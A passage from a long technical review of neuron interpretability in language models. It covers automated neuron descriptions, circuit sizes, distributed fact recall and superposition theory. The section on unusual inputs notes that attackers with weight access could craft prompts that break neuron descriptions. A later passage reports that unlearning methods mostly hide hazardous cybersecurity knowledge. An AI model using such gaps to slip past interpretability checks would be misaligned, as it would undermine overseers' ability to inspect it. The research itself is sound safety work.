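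The method also works worst in early layers, where the evidence for packing is strongest. Its output is noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and Gurnee and colleagues found packed neurons in Pythia's early layers. A low rate of double contributions is therefore much better evidence about the middle and later layers than about the early ones.

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a neuron's contribution keeps its meaning across layers. Earlier researchers had found that representations seem to change from layer to layer. If the same vector meant "John" in layer 29 and something else in layer 31, a neuron would need a different description for each layer that reads its output. In a model with 32 layers, a neuron in layer 5 could need 27 descriptions. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the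 same meaning in most of those layers.

A neuron's vector can keep its meaning across layers even though the J-lens needs a separate matrix for each one. The stream around the vector can fill with new material, and later layers can strengthen or weaken what the neuron added, without changing what the vector means. The meaning stays only roughly the same, and only across most layers, so there may be exceptions, but one description of what a neuron adds is usually enough.

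### Why the results improved so much after 2023

In 2023, fewer than 1% of neurons in GPT-2 XL had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Results have improved since then, but researchers have also changed what writes the explanations, which models they study, which activations they use and what they count as "one thing". The improvement is much less surprising if most of it comes from the last two changes.

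Better describers clearly account for some of it. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $0.046 each, or some $21,000 in total. They separately collected the texts with the most positive and most negative activations, had a model write 25 candidate descriptions, and kept the one that best predicted activations on other text.

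Five candidate descriptions of one neuron in the last layer scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The worst referred vaguely to technical information and official documents, while the best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB". The neuron and the model were the same each time, so the difference in scores came from the descriptions. An investigator who tried only one description would probably have concluded that the neuron had no clear meaning.

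Choi and colleagues also found that scores rose smoothly with the number of candidates, following a simple mathematical curve closely enough that they could predict the gain from more computing. We would expect this if the obstacle is scale, because more work keeps producing better descriptions. Scores can't exceed 1, though, so the gains must eventually shrink, and the curve doesn't show how many neurons will still have poor descriptions at that point.

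The automated descriptions averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for descriptions by human experts. The 2023 average was far lower (0.147 in the one layer of GPT-2 XL that Bills and colleagues compared with optimised directions). People could already read lists of texts in 2023, so the human score of 0.55 suggests that better AI describers don't fully explain the increase. Choi and colleagues had also trained a better model for predicting activations from descriptions, and they scored on 20 top texts and five random ones instead of five of each. Any of these changes could have raised the scores even if the neurons were no closer to doing one job each.

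Requiring a single description per neuron may also have lowered the early scores. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that this requirement produces vague generalisations, because many neurons respond to several, often unrelated, patterns. Its AI agents repeatedly revise their descriptions, using the neuron's activations as feedback. Tigges and colleagues also allow a neuron to have several modes. Both approaches would improve the descriptions of a polysemantic neuron, but the neuron would remain polysemantic.

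Low scores haven't disappeared either. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces a transformer that keeps only its strongest neurons active, and compares it with an ordinary one that predicts text equally well. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described 100 random neurons in the sparse transformer, then used each description to judge which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The model was right 86.6 percent of the time, a relative improvement of 43 percent over its score on the ordinary transformer, which implies that the ordinary transformer's score was about 61 percent.

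That 61 percent is far below the 95 percent that Tigges and colleagues found, although both tests are about whether a neuron fires on a given text. GPT-4o-mini is a much weaker describer than an agent that can run experiments, and the test sampled active examples in proportion to their strength, so it included some weaker firings. The ordinary network may also have had messier neurons than Qwen does. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it shows that a quick method on an ordinary network can still produce 2023-style results in 2026.

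The effect of the change of model is the hardest part to judge. GPT-2 XL has no gated neurons, and it is far smaller and less capable than current models. Someone could measure the effect by running the agents of 2026 on GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. At the price Choi and colleagues paid, describing all of them would cost only about $14,000, though agents that run experiments would presumably cost more. If the old neurons proved nearly as easy to interpret as new ones, the describers were the main problem; otherwise, something about newer models has made their neurons easier to interpret.

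The 2023 scores already relied on strong activations for half of the excerpts, so looking only at strong activations explains less of the improvement than one might expect. It does help explain why Goodfire's results look so much better than those of Huang and colleagues, who counted any activation above zero as a firing in their audit.

The definition of "one thing" has changed in more than one way. In 2023, researchers usually asked whether the texts that activate a neuron have something in common. By that standard, the "John" neuron responds to at least two things. Shone and Dunlap ask what the neuron adds, and by their standard it does one thing. Tigges and colleagues compare the neurons that drive it and the neurons that use its output, and might find one mode or two, depending on how much weight they give to each side. Even Cammarata's figure of 90 percent depends partly on whether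 closely related idioms in two languages count as one job.

Changing the definition doesn't always weaken the claim. If a neuron always adds "John" and later layers use it in the same way, "adds John" is a short, true description of its effect, and people in 2023 were wrong to regard such a neuron as opaque. But predicting when it will add "John" still requires a possibly long list of the Johns it responds to.

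### Weak firings

According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Descriptions of the neurons are also most precise in these ranges. Zeroing the large majority of weak activations raised the model's loss by only a few percent, which gives Tigges and colleagues a reason the researchers of 2023 lacked to concentrate on the strong ones.

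Choi and colleagues found that some of the neurons that mattered most to a particular behaviour had activations outside the top percentile, where the descriptions might not apply. This doesn't necessarily contradict Goodfire's result, because an activation at the 98th percentile is outside the top 1 percent but still above Goodfire's cutoff. But describing a neuron from its 20 most extreme texts, as many automated methods do, can miss firings that the model uses.

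Average loss is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. Suppose the weak activations are essential on one token in a million, and removing them raises the loss on that token by 5, enough to ruin the prediction. The average loss rises by 0.000005, too little to notice. The weak activations may well be mostly noise, but a small change in average loss can't show that all of them are.

### Unusual inputs

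testingthewaters raises a different problem, which is that the value of Goodfire's results depends on which prompts and documents the researchers used. Descriptions that work on ordinary web pages might fail on exactly the inputs that matter for safety.

In the BERT study, too, patterns found in one collection of text did not hold in the others. Modern corpora are much larger and more varied, but they still have gaps. Choi and colleagues used a million chats and about 10 billion tokens of web text, but they cut every excerpt to 95 tokens, 30 of which were a standard chat header. They therefore could not have observed a neuron that fires only after several pages of a story or late in a long conversation.

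The kinds of text that testingthewaters wants researchers to try probably differ in how likely they are to break a description of a neuron. Patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself need not break one, because a description such as "fires when a sequence from earlier in the text repeats" applies even to sequences that nobody has seen before. Glitch tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", are more likely to. A model has a token for each of these strings but almost never met them in training, so training could do little to shape how neurons respond to them. The list also includes system prompts and the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. Later training may have given these texts a special influence that can't be inferred from their frequency on the web.

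Malicious prompts are the most serious case, because the people who write them are looking for rare failures. If researchers check 10 billion independent tokens and never see a neuron fire for some unexpected reason, they can be 95 percent confident that this happens less than about three times in 10 billion tokens of similar text. That is enough for ordinary use, but it doesn't cover attackers, who choose their text deliberately. Goodfire's agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the corpus, and an attacker with access to the weights could do the same. Later neurons may not respond normally to an activation that far outside the usual range.

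In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by the passages that activated them most strongly, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The descriptions were therefore accurate enough to pick out useful neurons for a kind of text that matters to safety researchers. But recognising harmful text is easier than predicting how a neuron will respond to a prompt designed to mislead the model.

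testingthewaters doesn't give an example of a neuron whose description fails on unusual text, so for now the objection identifies a missing test rather than a failed one. Researchers could run that test by writing descriptions from ordinary text and then scoring them separately on long documents, glitch tokens and malicious prompts. inneratom-ai is planning a labelling study of Cammarata's 90 percent figure, which would be a natural place to include them.

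## How many neurons does one computation use?

Accurate descriptions of neurons are most useful when a researcher has to combine only a few of them. If a model's choice between "is" and "are" depends on 200 neurons, someone could read all 200 descriptions in an afternoon. If it depends on 200,000, nobody could follow the computation, even if every description were accurate. In 2026, researchers got numbers close to both of these for models with about 8 billion parameters, mainly because they were counting different things.

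### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues used sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". They paired each opening with one whose subject has the opposite number, such as "The secretary near the cars". They wanted to explain how much higher Llama 3.1 8B scores the right verb form than the wrong one. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit in the model and 40 other pairs to test it.

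Counting the neurons in a computation first requires deciding what counts as a neuron. Earlier circuit studies used the coordinates of the MLP block's output. Circuits built from those coordinates are about a hundred times larger than circuits built from the activations, so this choice made neurons look much worse than they are. The activations' importance scores were also more extreme, so a few top neurons account for more of the behaviour.

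Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so switching off each one in turn would take 458,752 runs per sentence. Arora and colleagues estimated the effects from derivatives instead. They ran the model on a sentence $x$ and its twin $x'$, recorded each neuron's activation $v$ on both, and calculated how quickly the verb score $m$ changes with that activation:

$$\text{attribution}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

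If a neuron's activation is 3 on the plural sentence and 1 on the singular one, and the slope is 0.1, the neuron's estimated contribution to the right verb's lead is (3 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.2.

The slope changes between the two activations, so a standard method, integrated gradients, averages it over several points between them. This took ten backward passes through the network, and the results can be noisy in deep models. The alternative, RelP, holds the attention pattern, the rescaling factors and the curved part of SiLU fixed at their values on the current sentence. This simplifies the calculation enough to need only one backward pass.

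RelP also needs a correction for gated neurons, which multiply two readings. If the readings are 3 and 2, their product is 6 (leaving out the fixed factor). Tracing the product back through either reading credits that reading with all 6, so the two credits add up to 12. RelP halves each credit so that they add up to 6.

These approximations only rank the neurons. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues kept the top-ranked neurons in the original model, held all the others at their average activations, and measured what they call faithfulness:

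$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here "nothing" means every neuron is set to its average. If the right verb leads by 4 points in the whole model, by 0 when every neuron is averaged, and by 3.8 when only the circuit works normally, faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, reverses the test by averaging the circuit and leaving everything else alone, and should be close to 0. A circuit can pass the first test and fail the second if other neurons can do the same job.

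About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features had seemed smaller than circuits made of neurons. They were still modestly smaller with integrated gradients, but the difference disappeared with RelP. Neurons were also competitive with these features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, so researchers don't need to train a sparse autoencoder to get a small circuit on this task.

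Two hundred neurons are about 0.04 percent of the model's total, and the number of different neurons may be lower still, because the same neuron at two token positions counts twice. But the rest of the network still contributes, because the averages come from very similar sentences and preserve whatever those sentences have in common, such as being in English and needing a verb next. The 200 neurons determine which form of the verb the model prefers, but many more are needed to produce a verb at all.

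Arora and colleagues had more trouble finding the important connections. Starting with the top 1,000 neurons, their best method needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. But 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and they have at most 19,900 pairs among them, so far fewer than 100,000 connections should be enough. The large number is probably due more to how the method picks connections than to dense interactions in the model.

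### Capitals, sums and opposites

Verb agreement is a choice between two words in a fixed sentence pattern. Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is harder because a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. In the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that were each responsible for at least 0.5 percent of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, not counting 12 neurons that are active on every task.

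From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. They then strengthened, weakened or reversed each group, and for five of the six this could change the model's answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

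This is good evidence that some intermediate steps of a computation pass through interpretable neurons. It is much weaker evidence about the other 234 neurons, because the researchers chose the 23 for being easy to understand. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They also gave the model 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. For every last digit, they found at least one neuron whose contribution distinguished sums ending in that digit from other sums. With hundreds of thousands of neurons to search, some might match any pattern by chance, so they also looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after dividing by other numbers. They found almost none, apart from one for 2 and one for 5, the numbers one would expect to matter in base ten.

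The automated descriptions did not mention this role. One neuron contributes when a sum ends in 7, but its description is about years ending in 7 in texts on US presidents and historical timelines. That may accurately describe when the neuron fires most strongly on ordinary text, and a clever reader might guess the connection, but someone who had only the descriptions of this circuit would probably not realise that it adds numbers. Even a small circuit with a true description for every neuron can be hard to understand if the descriptions are based on the wrong contexts.

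The number of neurons also depends on the computation. One neuron could change the answer to most of the capital questions. But when Arora and colleagues asked for opposites in nine languages, they found no neuron that represented "opposite" in general. Hundreds of neurons tracked the language of the prompt, and no single neuron controlled the language of the answer.

### Keeping every prediction nearly intact

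A model does far more at each token than choose between two verb forms. To find out how many neurons it needs for all of this, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest activations in each layer for each token and set the rest to zero. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations raised the loss by 2.9 percent.

If the loss started at 2.00, it rose to 2.058. This means the model gives the correct next token about 6 percent less probability on average. That is a small drop given that more than nine in ten activations were removed, although the average may hide greater damage in some cases. Tigges and colleagues also worked on restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative activations", presumably those where the gate and up readings are both negative. A negative gate reading keeps the activation small, so a rule that keeps only strong activations would remove most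 double-negative ones.

Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's router chose, or 7.8 percent. This headline figure excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which they left untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean*, inneratom-ai included the shared expert and calculated that they had kept about 18 percent of the model's active neurons.

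This implies that the shared expert has about 500 neurons per layer. The original experiment kept all of them, whether or not they were strong. So 7.8 percent is too low for the whole model, but 18 percent is higher than necessary. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared and chosen experts' neurons together, 12 percent were enough to keep the loss within the same limit. The model therefore still needs only about 550 of the roughly 4,600 active neurons in each layer.

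Even 12 percent probably overestimates the minimum. A strongly activated neuron isn't necessarily important, because its effect also depends on its output vector and on what later layers do with that output. Setting a neuron to zero also disrupts the network more than holding it at its average. A neuron whose activation is always close to −0.1 carries almost no information about the text, but setting thousands of such neurons to zero can shift the whole stream. Repeating the experiment with averages instead of zeros would probably show that fewer neurons are enough.

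The router also complicates the result because it excludes most experts before anyone counts neurons. In the two models that inneratom-ai checked, the router's sorting of tokens accounted for much of the neurons' apparent selectivity. But *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) compared experts with ordinary MLP blocks by sparse probing and found that expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic. The difference was larger in models whose routers used a smaller share of the experts.

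These findings are compatible, because a neuron that receives only one kind of text can have a short description even if training did nothing special to the neuron. The reason the description is short matters mainly for claims about neurons in general, because an ordinary (dense) model has no router to sort its tokens. Someone explaining this particular model can mostly ignore that reason, since its router will keep sorting tokens in the same way.

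### Larger models use a smaller share but more neurons

To see how the count changes with model size, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. Seventeen of the models were dense. In all four dense families, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

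The change was greatest in Google's Gemma 3 family. The smallest model has about 37,000 neurons and needs 37.9 percent of them, or about 14,000, per token. The largest has about 1.33 million and needs 21.5 percent, or about 286,000. The largest model therefore has 36 times as many neurons but needs about 20.5 times as many per token. Part of the increase in neurons needed comes from depth, because the smallest model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The number needed in an average layer rises about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

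The families differ in how wide a range of sizes they cover, so the last column of this table converts each rise to the average for one doubling of the parameters:

| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 49% |
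| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 18% |

The smallest Granite model needs more neurons per token than an OLMo model with more than three times as many parameters, so a model's design or training must make a large difference. We shouldn't assume that the 20-fold rise in Gemma 3 holds for all models.

The loss budget may also exaggerate the trend a little. Larger models usually start with lower loss, so a 2.9 percent rise allows them a smaller absolute increase. The increase is 0.087 if the loss starts at 3, but only 0.058 if it starts at 2. A fixed absolute budget might produce a smaller rise in the number of neurons, though it is unlikely to remove a 20-fold difference.

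The study's results don't fully support its title. A model can need 286,000 neurons for a token even if each does a single job, so the counts don't contradict Cammarata's estimate that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job. inneratom-ai limits the claim to a definition of "clean" based on sparsity. The counts do show that we can't conclude from Goodfire's result on one model that larger models will be easier to follow.

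Both sides of the dispute about packing predict a falling share, so the fall doesn't settle that dispute either. The more specialised neurons that Cammarata found in larger image models would each fire on fewer inputs, lowering the share active at any one time. A network that packs unrelated features together would also become sparser if extra neurons gave it room to separate them. Neither side predicts exactly how the total number of active neurons should change.

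Explaining a prediction is easier than the figure of 286,000 neurons suggests, because most of them presumably have little to do with any one behaviour. Similarly, about 200 neurons were enough to explain the choice of verb in a model that needs far more for everything else. Descriptions of neurons can also be reused across tokens. But a general explanation of why the model wrote what it did, with no particular question in mind, would have more parts in a larger model.

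### Why removing a few neurons doesn't remove a fact

Fact recall may be the hardest kind of computation to tie to a few neurons. Shone and Dunlap cite Nanda and colleagues (2023) and Chughtai and colleagues (2024) as earlier evidence that it is spread across many neurons. Chughtai and colleagues described recall as a sum of several separate mechanisms, each of which adds to the right answer's score.

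When many neurons each add a little to an answer's score, the model can lose several of them and still give the same answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, 60 neurons each add 0.2 to the score of "Paris", and "Paris" leads the next candidate by 6 points. Switching off any ten of these neurons reduces the lead to 4, so the model still answers "Paris". It would get the answer wrong only if more than 30 were switched off. The computation is distributed in the sense that no single neuron is necessary or sufficient for the answer.

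Checking only whether the answer changes can be misleading. In this example, cutting the lead by 2 points makes "Paris" about seven times less likely relative to its rival, but "Paris" is still the top answer. A researcher who looked only at the top answer would record no effect and might conclude that the ten neurons had nothing to do with the fact.

Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They also found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They concluded that facts are distributed but still readable, and that models recall them through several interpretable paths.

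"Distributed" can describe two different arrangements. In the four-unit code for sixteen coloured shapes, no unit means anything alone, and flipping one unit turns a red triangle into a different object. In the sum for "Paris", each neuron could have a clear meaning, such as "France" or "capital cities", and removing one only makes the right answer a little less likely. The first arrangement would make neurons opaque, but Shone and Dunlap's result is evidence for the second.

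The strength of the evidence depends on how closely the concepts have to be related to the fact. A prompt about France will activate many France-related neurons, including some that have no influence on the answer. The useful comparison is between the neurons that change the answer and others active on the same prompt. If both groups look equally related to the fact, the descriptions identify the subject of the prompt but don't explain how the model recalls the fact. The descriptions also have to explain why the model answers "Paris" rather than "Lyon", since a neuron that adds "French cities" makes both more likely. A good test would be to give someone only the neurons' descriptions and activations and ask which answer the model gave.

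Other research suggests that a model can spread its knowledge over more components and still have components that are easier to interpret. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one by masking the ten most important attention heads, the units that move information between positions. Performance on a test of factual relations fell by less than 10 percent in the mixture-of-experts model and by more than 50 percent in the dense one, so knowledge seems to depend less on a few heads in the former. Yet Herbst and colleagues found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are less polysemantic. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies looked at different components and ten heads are a smaller part of a model that has more of them.

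AlexNet, an older image model, provides evidence on the other side. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared its neurons with its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found the components more interpretable. The paper attributes this to AlexNet's distributed representations.

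The advantage in completeness is not very surprising, because principal components are chosen to capture as much variation as possible in a few directions. The user study is harder to dismiss, because that procedure does not favour directions that people can understand. The result is a good reason not to assume that distributed computations are always readable. It is weaker evidence about current language models, because AlexNet dates from 2012 and, like InceptionV1 with its messy later layers, has no residual connections.

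A computation that is distributed but readable should count as an obstacle of scale. The tireless investigators imagined at the start would be able to describe every neuron. Combining 60 descriptions to explain one fact would be more work than reading one, but it wouldn't require a new unit of analysis. The computation would count as opaque only if the individual descriptions failed, or were too vague to explain the answer however many were combined.

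This kind of scale can make it hard to delete knowledge from a model. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. One might expect this if many parts of a model support a fact, since training can suppress the answer with a few changes and leave most of those parts in place. Examining neurons did help show how the methods worked, so a researcher could at least find out that the knowledge was still there.

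## Can neurons compute more features than there are neurons?

In the "Paris" example, 60 neurons together perform one function. In superposition, by contrast, a small set of neurons would perform many more unrelated functions than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed that toy networks can do at least some computation this way. In a language model, however, superposition could occur in the residual stream, among the neurons, or in both, and only superposition among the neurons would make them hard to interpret.

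### Storing features and computing them

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the conditions for packed storage: far fewer active features than dimensions, and far fewer dimensions than total features. These conditions can hold in any list of numbers that represents features, including the residual stream.

According to *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), a layer computes in superposition if it outputs more features than it has neurons, whether or not its inputs are in superposition. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) contrasts this with monosemantic computation, in which every feature has its own neuron.

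The pentagon shows that a network can store more features than it has coordinates without computing more features than it has neurons. It stores five features in two numbers but reads them out with five ReLUs, one per feature. If we treat those ReLUs as the neurons of the next layer, each computes a single feature. A transformer could do the same on a much larger scale. Qwen3-32B has 1,638,400 neurons and a residual stream of 5,120 coordinates, or 320 neurons per coordinate. So even if every neuron computed exactly one feature, the stream would almost certainly hold more features than it has coordinates.

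### 3,321 ANDs from 738 neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a very simple computation, detecting whether two features are both present. The straightforward method gives each pair its own neuron, like the ReLU(x + y − 1) neuron in the two-neuron network. For 1,000 features, this requires 499,500 neurons.

Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. The neuron counts how many of them are present and subtracts 1, so it fires when at least two are present. Averaging all the neurons connected to both A and B shows whether both features are present. If A and C are present instead, most of these neurons don't fire, because few of them are also connected to C.

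A small version is easier to check if it uses a regular arrangement from combinatorics, called an inversive plane, instead of random subsets. This version has 82 features and 738 neurons, and each neuron connects to ten features. Any two features share exactly ten neurons, and any three share exactly one.

| Features present | Reading for "A and B" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C | 0.1 |
| A, C and D | 0.2 |
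| A and ten others, but not B | 1 |

When A and C are on, only one of the ten neurons shared by A and B is also connected to C. That neuron outputs 1 and the other nine output 0, so the average is 0.1. The 738 neurons therefore give usable readings for all 3,321 pairs, or 4.5 pairs per neuron, as long as few features are on at once. When eleven are on, a false reading can be as high as a true one.

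Each of these neurons fires for 45 different pairs, and which features share a neuron doesn't depend on what they mean. So if language models compute like this, their neurons are opaque, and more so in larger versions, where each neuron fires for more unrelated features.

The savings also grow with size, at least on paper. For a fixed error and unpacked inputs, the number of neurons needed rises only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If the inputs are themselves packed, it rises roughly as the square root. But Hänni and colleagues point out that these results are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as networks become very large. Their proof for $m$ unpacked features and an error of $\varepsilon$ uses a number of neurons of the order of

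$$\frac{(\log m)^8}{\varepsilon^2}$$

If we set the unknown constant to 1, packing 1,000 features with an error of 0.1 takes about 500 million neurons, a thousand times as many as the clean method needs. Packing starts to need fewer neurons than the clean method somewhere between 100,000 and a million features. A real network may do much better than the proof guarantees, as the 82-feature example does, but the theorem doesn't show that packing saves neurons in a layer of realistic size.

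Hänni and colleagues also proved that in a wide enough layer with *random* weights, each pairwise AND can be read off as a weighted sum of the neurons. This makes it harder to find evidence of packed computation in real models, because a classifier trained to read a feature from a layer's neurons may succeed even if the model makes no use of that feature.

### How errors grow, and what limits the number of functions

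An error of 0.1 may be harmless in one layer, but errors can grow as they pass through a deep network. An error of 0.01 that tripled at each layer would reach 0.81 after four layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each computing layer to shrink the interference before the next step. With these corrections, a network with $d$ neurons per layer can imitate a circuit with about $d^{1.5}$ logic gates per layer, but it needs twice as many layers as the circuit.

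The number of weights also limits how many chosen features a layer can compute. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, reads from and writes to 1,000 coordinates, and has to output the ANDs of particular pairs of features, drawn from 10,000. There are about 50 million possible pairs, so specifying one takes about 26 bits. The layer has two million weights. If each can hold 2 bits, they can specify at most about 156,000 pairs, which is far more than the number of neurons but far fewer than the number of possible pairs. A random layer can exceed this limit only because its weights don't specify particular pairs, and some later set of weights still has to pick out the useful ones.

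The same counting applies to larger pieces of computation. A small network 16 neurons wide has 256 weights between one layer and the next. A network 4,096 neurons wide has about 16.8 million, as many as 65,536 of the small networks combined, but it has enough neurons for only 256 of them if they share none. In principle, the number of weights, rather than the number of neurons, limits how much a network can compute. Finding out whether training gets anywhere near that limit requires studying real networks.

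### Linsefors's reasons for expecting clean neurons

Linsefors doesn't expect networks to use this freedom, even at full capacity, where they have the most reason to compress.

One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. Suppose a stream with 5,120 coordinates carries 100 equally strong signals in random directions. A neuron tuned to some other signal would read 1 if that signal were present, but in its absence the neuron typically picks up noise of about 0.14. If neurons fire above 0.5, about 4 of the 25,600 in a layer fire by mistake. If features also share neurons, and this adds as much noise again, the typical noise rises only to 0.20, but about 150 neurons fire by mistake. The inputs to this example are invented, but false alarms tend to rise steeply once noise gets near a threshold, so a network could well work with superposition in either the stream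 or the neurons but not in both.

She also points out that the stream needs more compression than the neurons do. This is a good reason to expect crowding in the stream, but a weaker reason to expect none among the neurons. Anthropic believed in 2023 that an MLP layer probably represents more features than it has neurons. And 25,600 neurons are certainly too few to assign one to every person a model has information about.

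Error correction could reduce the noise, but Linsefors thinks it is probably not worth the cost. The headline result of Hänni and colleagues seems to contradict her. Doubling the number of layers to get $d^{1.5}$ gates instead of $d$ looks like a bargain, because with 25,600 neurons it means 160 times as many gates. But the full theorem also depends on $s$, the number of features active at once. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a circuit with $m$ gates per layer needs a network of width

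$$d = m^{2/3}s^2$$

With ten active features, 25,600 neurons can compute only 4,096 gates, fewer than if each neuron computed one. The gain disappears once more than five features are active. A better construction may exist, but this one supports Linsefors at realistic sizes.

Hänni and colleagues cite what they call weak evidence that real models correct errors. Heimersheim and Mendel slightly altered the activations of GPT-2 small and found that its output barely changed. This result doesn't distinguish between the two views, because clean neurons with thresholds would also ignore small disturbances in a crowded stream.

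### Counting the live pieces of the weights

Linsefors's remaining reason is a measurement from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a study she co-wrote. The study's method, parameter decomposition, breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations.

Bushnaq had argued earlier that activations can be a bad basis for counting features. A model might represent 1,000 animals in a space with 50 dimensions, which stand for attributes such as size and furriness. One circuit might look up facts about elephants, while another uses size and works equally well for houses. The size circuit seems to have a thousand connections if researchers list the animals as features, and the elephant circuit seems to have fifty if they list the attributes. Starting with the weights avoids having to choose between the two lists, because each circuit's weights show which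 direction it reads.

The method rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{T}$$

Each subcomponent measures how much of its input lies along a single direction $V_c$ and adds a proportional amount of a single direction $U_c$ to its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can in principle find more subcomponents than there are neurons.

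A second network estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each token. A score of 0 means researchers should be able to remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output, and a score of 1 means they can't. Training pushes the scores down, while an adversarial search looks for the combination of low-scoring subcomponents whose removal changes the output most. A subcomponent is "alive" if the model needs it on at least some text.

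Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. According to Linsefors, the MLP blocks had fewer live subcomponents than neurons. We would expect the opposite if the neurons were computing many more functions than there are neurons.

A low count of live subcomponents is evidence against superposition only if they come from the output matrix. In the example with 738 neurons, the input matrix splits naturally into 82 subcomponents, each of which connects one feature to its 90 neurons. A perfect decomposition would therefore find only 82 live subcomponents there, although the layer makes 3,321 ANDs available. The output matrix is more informative because each AND that the layer sends on in its own direction needs its own subcomponent.

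A low number of functions doesn't make the neurons readable either, because they can still be misaligned with the neurons. Evidence that functions line up with neurons has to come from studies of neurons, such as those by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap.

The method could also have missed some mechanisms. Training rewards it for needing few subcomponents, and a mechanism that the model uses on one token in ten million barely affects the result. Whatever the subcomponents fail to capture goes into a remainder, which the method treats as unimportant by definition. Two mechanisms that always occur together may show up as one. But a mechanism that needs several subcomponents is counted several times, so the count could also be too high.

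I would put more weight on the count if the method had also found more subcomponents than neurons in a network known to compute in superposition. Earlier versions recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that work on packed inputs, but those inputs involve superposition in storage rather than computation. The four-layer model is also much smaller than Qwen3-32B. So the count fits Linsefors's view, and could have contradicted it, but it doesn't settle the question for large models.

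### How a model can know more facts than it has neurons

Language models store far more facts than they have neurons, but this doesn't prove that their neurons are shared, because a fact doesn't need a neuron of its own. A model could store 20 facts about each of 200 countries, such as its capital, language and currency, using one neuron for each country and one for each kind of question. The France neuron adds all 20 answers about France to the stream, and the capital neuron adds all 200 capitals. When someone asks for the capital of France, both neurons fire. "Paris" gets two points, one from each neuron, while "French" and "Rome" get only one each.

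These 220 neurons store 4,000 facts, and each neuron has a short, true description. The facts are in the neurons' output vectors, which contain thousands of numbers each. The answers overlap in the residual stream rather than in the neurons.

More generally, the number of facts depends on the number of weights. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, cite earlier experiments in which language models stored $F$ facts in a number of parameters close to the theoretical optimum, which is proportional to

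$$F \log F$$

One MLP block of Qwen3-32B has about 393 million weights. If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is base two, that is enough for about 16 million facts, or 640 per neuron.

Garcia and colleagues also show that an MLP can reach this rate without readable neurons. They give a gated MLP random input weights and calculate the output weights with a formula, without any training. For each question, such as the capital of France, the MLP's output matches the right answer better than any other. One would not expect to learn anything useful about the facts from a short description of a neuron with random input weights.

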